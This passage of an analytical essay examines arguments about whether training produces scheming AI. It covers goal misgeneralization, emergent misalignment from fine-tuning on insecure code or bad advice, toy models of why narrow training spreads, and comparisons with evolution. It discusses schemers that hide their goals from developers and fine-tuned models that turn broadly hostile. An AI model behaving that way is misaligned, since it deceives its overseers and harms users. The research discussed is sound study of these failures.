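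Both have a point. The commenter is probably right about measures chosen in ignorance, but training data contain a lot of very specific information. One experiment that came up in the discussion of Belrose and Pope's post shows how a small amount of data can change what a program learns. Langosco and colleagues trained a program to fetch a coin in a video game where the coin was always at the right-hand end. The program learned to go right and ignored the coin when it was elsewhere. Moving the coin in a couple of per cent of the training games fixed this, even though countless strange rules would have fitted those games too. Byrnes replies that this program was far too simple to scheme. A model that can scheme would collect the coin wherever its developers put it, so moving the coin wouldn't reveal its goal.

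In *Counting Arguments and AI*, Gyges compares these arguments to those of creationists, who count the possible proteins, find that almost none work, and conclude that evolution could never have found a working one. The comparison is fair to arguments that ignore selection entirely, but not to Carlsmith's, which counts only models that already score highly. A closer biological parallel is a choice among equally fit forms, such as the 16-tile polyominoes, where frequency decided the outcome. In that case, though, researchers could list the forms and run the process that sampled them.

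### Narrow training, broad change

A model can also acquire unwanted behaviour as a by-product of training. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues reported a case they named emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned language models, which means training finished models further on a small, specialized set of examples. The examples were about 6,000 requests for help with code, each paired with an answer that contained an undisclosed security flaw. The models learned to write insecure code, but they also began to give hostile or harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. GPT-4o did so about 20% of the time on eight selected questions.

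*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open model for programming. It did not appear when the training answers contained secure code, or when they contained insecure code that the examples presented as educational. The code in the educational examples was still flawed, so what spread to other subjects was apparently linked to giving someone bad code without warning, and not to bad code itself.

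Other researchers got the same effect with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous tips about extreme sports. A model could fit the financial examples by becoming a bad financial adviser and changing nothing else, so why does it usually change so much more?

*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) cites Anna Soligo and colleagues, who found that the general solution is much easier to reach than the narrow one. Soligo's group could produce a narrowly misaligned model only by penalizing changes in its answers on other subjects. The general solution was more efficient, meaning that it fitted the training examples better for a parameter change of the same size, and more stable, meaning that its fit worsened less when the group disturbed the parameters.

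Zhang and colleagues looked for a narrow solution in another way. They trained one model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, on risky financial advice, and varied how the learning rate rose and fell during training. If some schedules led to a narrower solution, some runs should fit the training data better than others and still behave better elsewhere. They found small differences like this, but the differences shrank as they collected more answers. In most of their tests, the better a model fitted the bad advice, the worse it behaved in general. They varied only the learning rate schedule, so narrow solutions may be easy to reach by changing the training method in some other way.

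### Does "by-product" explain it or only name it?

The breeder's equation has a close counterpart for networks, which helps to show why a narrow change can be inefficient. Let J be a table that lists how much each behaviour changes when each parameter changes. A small step of gradient descent with learning rate η then changes the behaviours by

Δf = −η J Jᵀ ∇L

where ∇L lists how the training error depends on each behaviour, and Jᵀ is J with its rows and columns swapped. J Jᵀ plays the part that G plays in Δz = Gβ. Its off-diagonal entries show how far training one behaviour drags another along.

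Take a network with two parameters. Bad financial advice responds to them as (1, 0), and bad advice on everything else as (0.8, 0.6). This gives

J Jᵀ = [[1, 0.8], [0.8, 1]]

which is the same table as for the animal's front and back legs. A step of length 1 along (1, 0) raises bad financial advice by 1 and bad advice elsewhere by 0.8. The step (0.6, −0.8) has the same length and leaves other subjects alone, but raises bad financial advice by only 0.6. The narrow solution therefore needs a parameter change about 1.7 times as large. If the overlap were 0.99 instead of 0.8, it would need one about seven times as large.

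This accounts for the efficiency that Soligo and colleagues measured, at least for small changes, but it assumes the overlap. Calling emergent misalignment a "by-product" explains it if researchers can measure the overlap before fine-tuning and use it to predict the result. Otherwise, the label only restates that one behaviour came with another.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) come closest to such a prediction in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*. Before fine-tuning, they recorded a model's internal activity on 822 questions and measured how far the activity for each question was from the average for the training examples. After fine-tuning, the model gave more harmful answers to the questions that had been closer to that average. Across 12 combinations of models and training data, the average correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73, compared with −0.07 for the models without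 the harmful fine-tuning.

The figure probably makes the method look somewhat better than it is. Li and colleagues averaged the questions in groups of up to 20, which smooths out noise, and reported the layer of each network that gave the best result. For three of the four sets of training data, the closer questions were also more open-ended, and open-ended questions leave more room for a harmful answer. This can't fully explain the figure, because the insecure-code data didn't show this pattern.

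Distance also can't explain why the answers turn harmful instead of just odd. One popular explanation is that the model adopts a persona. Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found internal features linked to misaligned characters, and they could change the model's behaviour by strengthening or weakening those features. Li and colleagues dispute this explanation. When they prompted a model to act evil, its harmfulness didn't depend on distance from any training data. They also compared the internal directions associated with misalignment in models fine-tuned on different data. In one model, the directions for bad medical and bad financial advice were very similar (0.77 on a scale where 1 means identical), but those for medical advice and insecure code were unrelated (−0.04). Removing the insecure-code direction from the medical model made it more misaligned. This is good evidence against one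 universal "evil" direction, though a model might still represent the same character in several ways.

Part of the effect may have little to do with harmful content. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned models on real answers to chemistry questions from an online forum. The most downvoted answers caused more misalignment, but the most upvoted ones also caused some. Any fine-tuning may weaken a model's earlier safety training, and some of the bad behaviour may be behaviour that this training had suppressed.

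The effect also depends on details that should hardly matter if a model were just learning to be bad. Li and colleagues rewrote advice as code and code as advice while keeping the content, and the rate of misaligned answers fell by an average of 52.5%. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples seemed to realign a misaligned model almost at once, but most of the apparent recovery came from a difference in response length. With lengths matched, the models could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and realignment.

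Emergent misalignment may be a by-product, and it may also arise because many parameter settings produce it. If a solution survives small changes to the parameters, many nearby settings must give much the same result. The general solution survives such changes better than the narrow one, so it probably occupies a larger region of parameter space. Nobody has measured the two regions, though, and testing small changes only covers settings close to each solution.

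### How far training resembles evolution

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, use evolution to support their claim that trained AIs will have preferences very unlike ours. Contraception is a standard example in this debate. Natural selection favoured people who left more descendants, yet it produced people who want sex and often avoid having children. *Unfalsifiable Stories of Doom*, a reply to them, criticises them for offering an extended metaphor without clear premises or a theory that data could refute.

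The example does show that selecting for a result needn't produce a creature that wants that result. It doesn't show how often this happens in training, which depends on details that differ between training and evolution.

Mutations arise regardless of whether they help, whereas gradient descent computes which direction reduces the error fastest. In a network with n parameters, a random step changes the error only about 1/√n as much as an equally long step along the gradient, or a thousandth as much with a million parameters. The random step is also as likely to increase the error as to reduce it. The gradient's advantage weakens any argument that training will fail to find a good solution because such solutions are rare.

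The gradient contains no information about what the developers would want in situations the training examples don't cover, so a frequency-bias argument can still apply to the choice among solutions that fit those examples equally well.

The starting point is also different. Fine-tuning starts from a language model that has already been pretrained to predict enormous amounts of text, so a count over random parameters is the wrong measure for it. The outcome depends on which behaviours lie close to the pretrained model, just as a population's next form depends on which genotypes border its own. Carlsmith's count of goals leaves this out because it covers only the finished models, not the path training takes.

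Erden and Faltings (2025), in *Evolutionary Developmental Biology Can Serve as the Conceptual Foundation*, compare machine learning to the evolutionary theory of the mid-twentieth century, which explained adaptation by gradual change in populations and paid little attention to development. Machine learning likewise adjusts a large, unstructured network a little at a time until it fits the average of its data. They blame this for networks losing old skills when they learn new ones, and propose designs that borrow from development. Their diagnosis seems too sweeping, because choices such as the activation function and layer normalization already act somewhat like developmental rules, by making some functions much easier to produce than others.

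Models of gene networks suggest that selection can also shape which variants arise. Suppose the climate switches every 10,000 generations, and one lineage adapts 100 generations sooner than another because its genes are arranged so that a single mutation changes all the relevant traits together. If being poorly adapted lowers fitness by 5%, the quicker lineage gains an average of 5% × 100/10,000, or 0.05%. An advantage that small matters only in populations of thousands or more, and only if the genes stay with the variants they helped to produce, which sexual reproduction keeps separating from them. Most biologists therefore expect such arrangements to spread mainly because they are useful now, or at least harmless.

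Something similar happens more directly when a network is trained. J changes during training, because each change to the parameters also changes how the behaviours will respond to the next one. Pretraining builds features that many tasks share, so fine-tuning on one task also alters others. Developers can then select for adaptability deliberately by fine-tuning several pretrained models and keeping the one that responds best, a test that natural selection can't run in advance.
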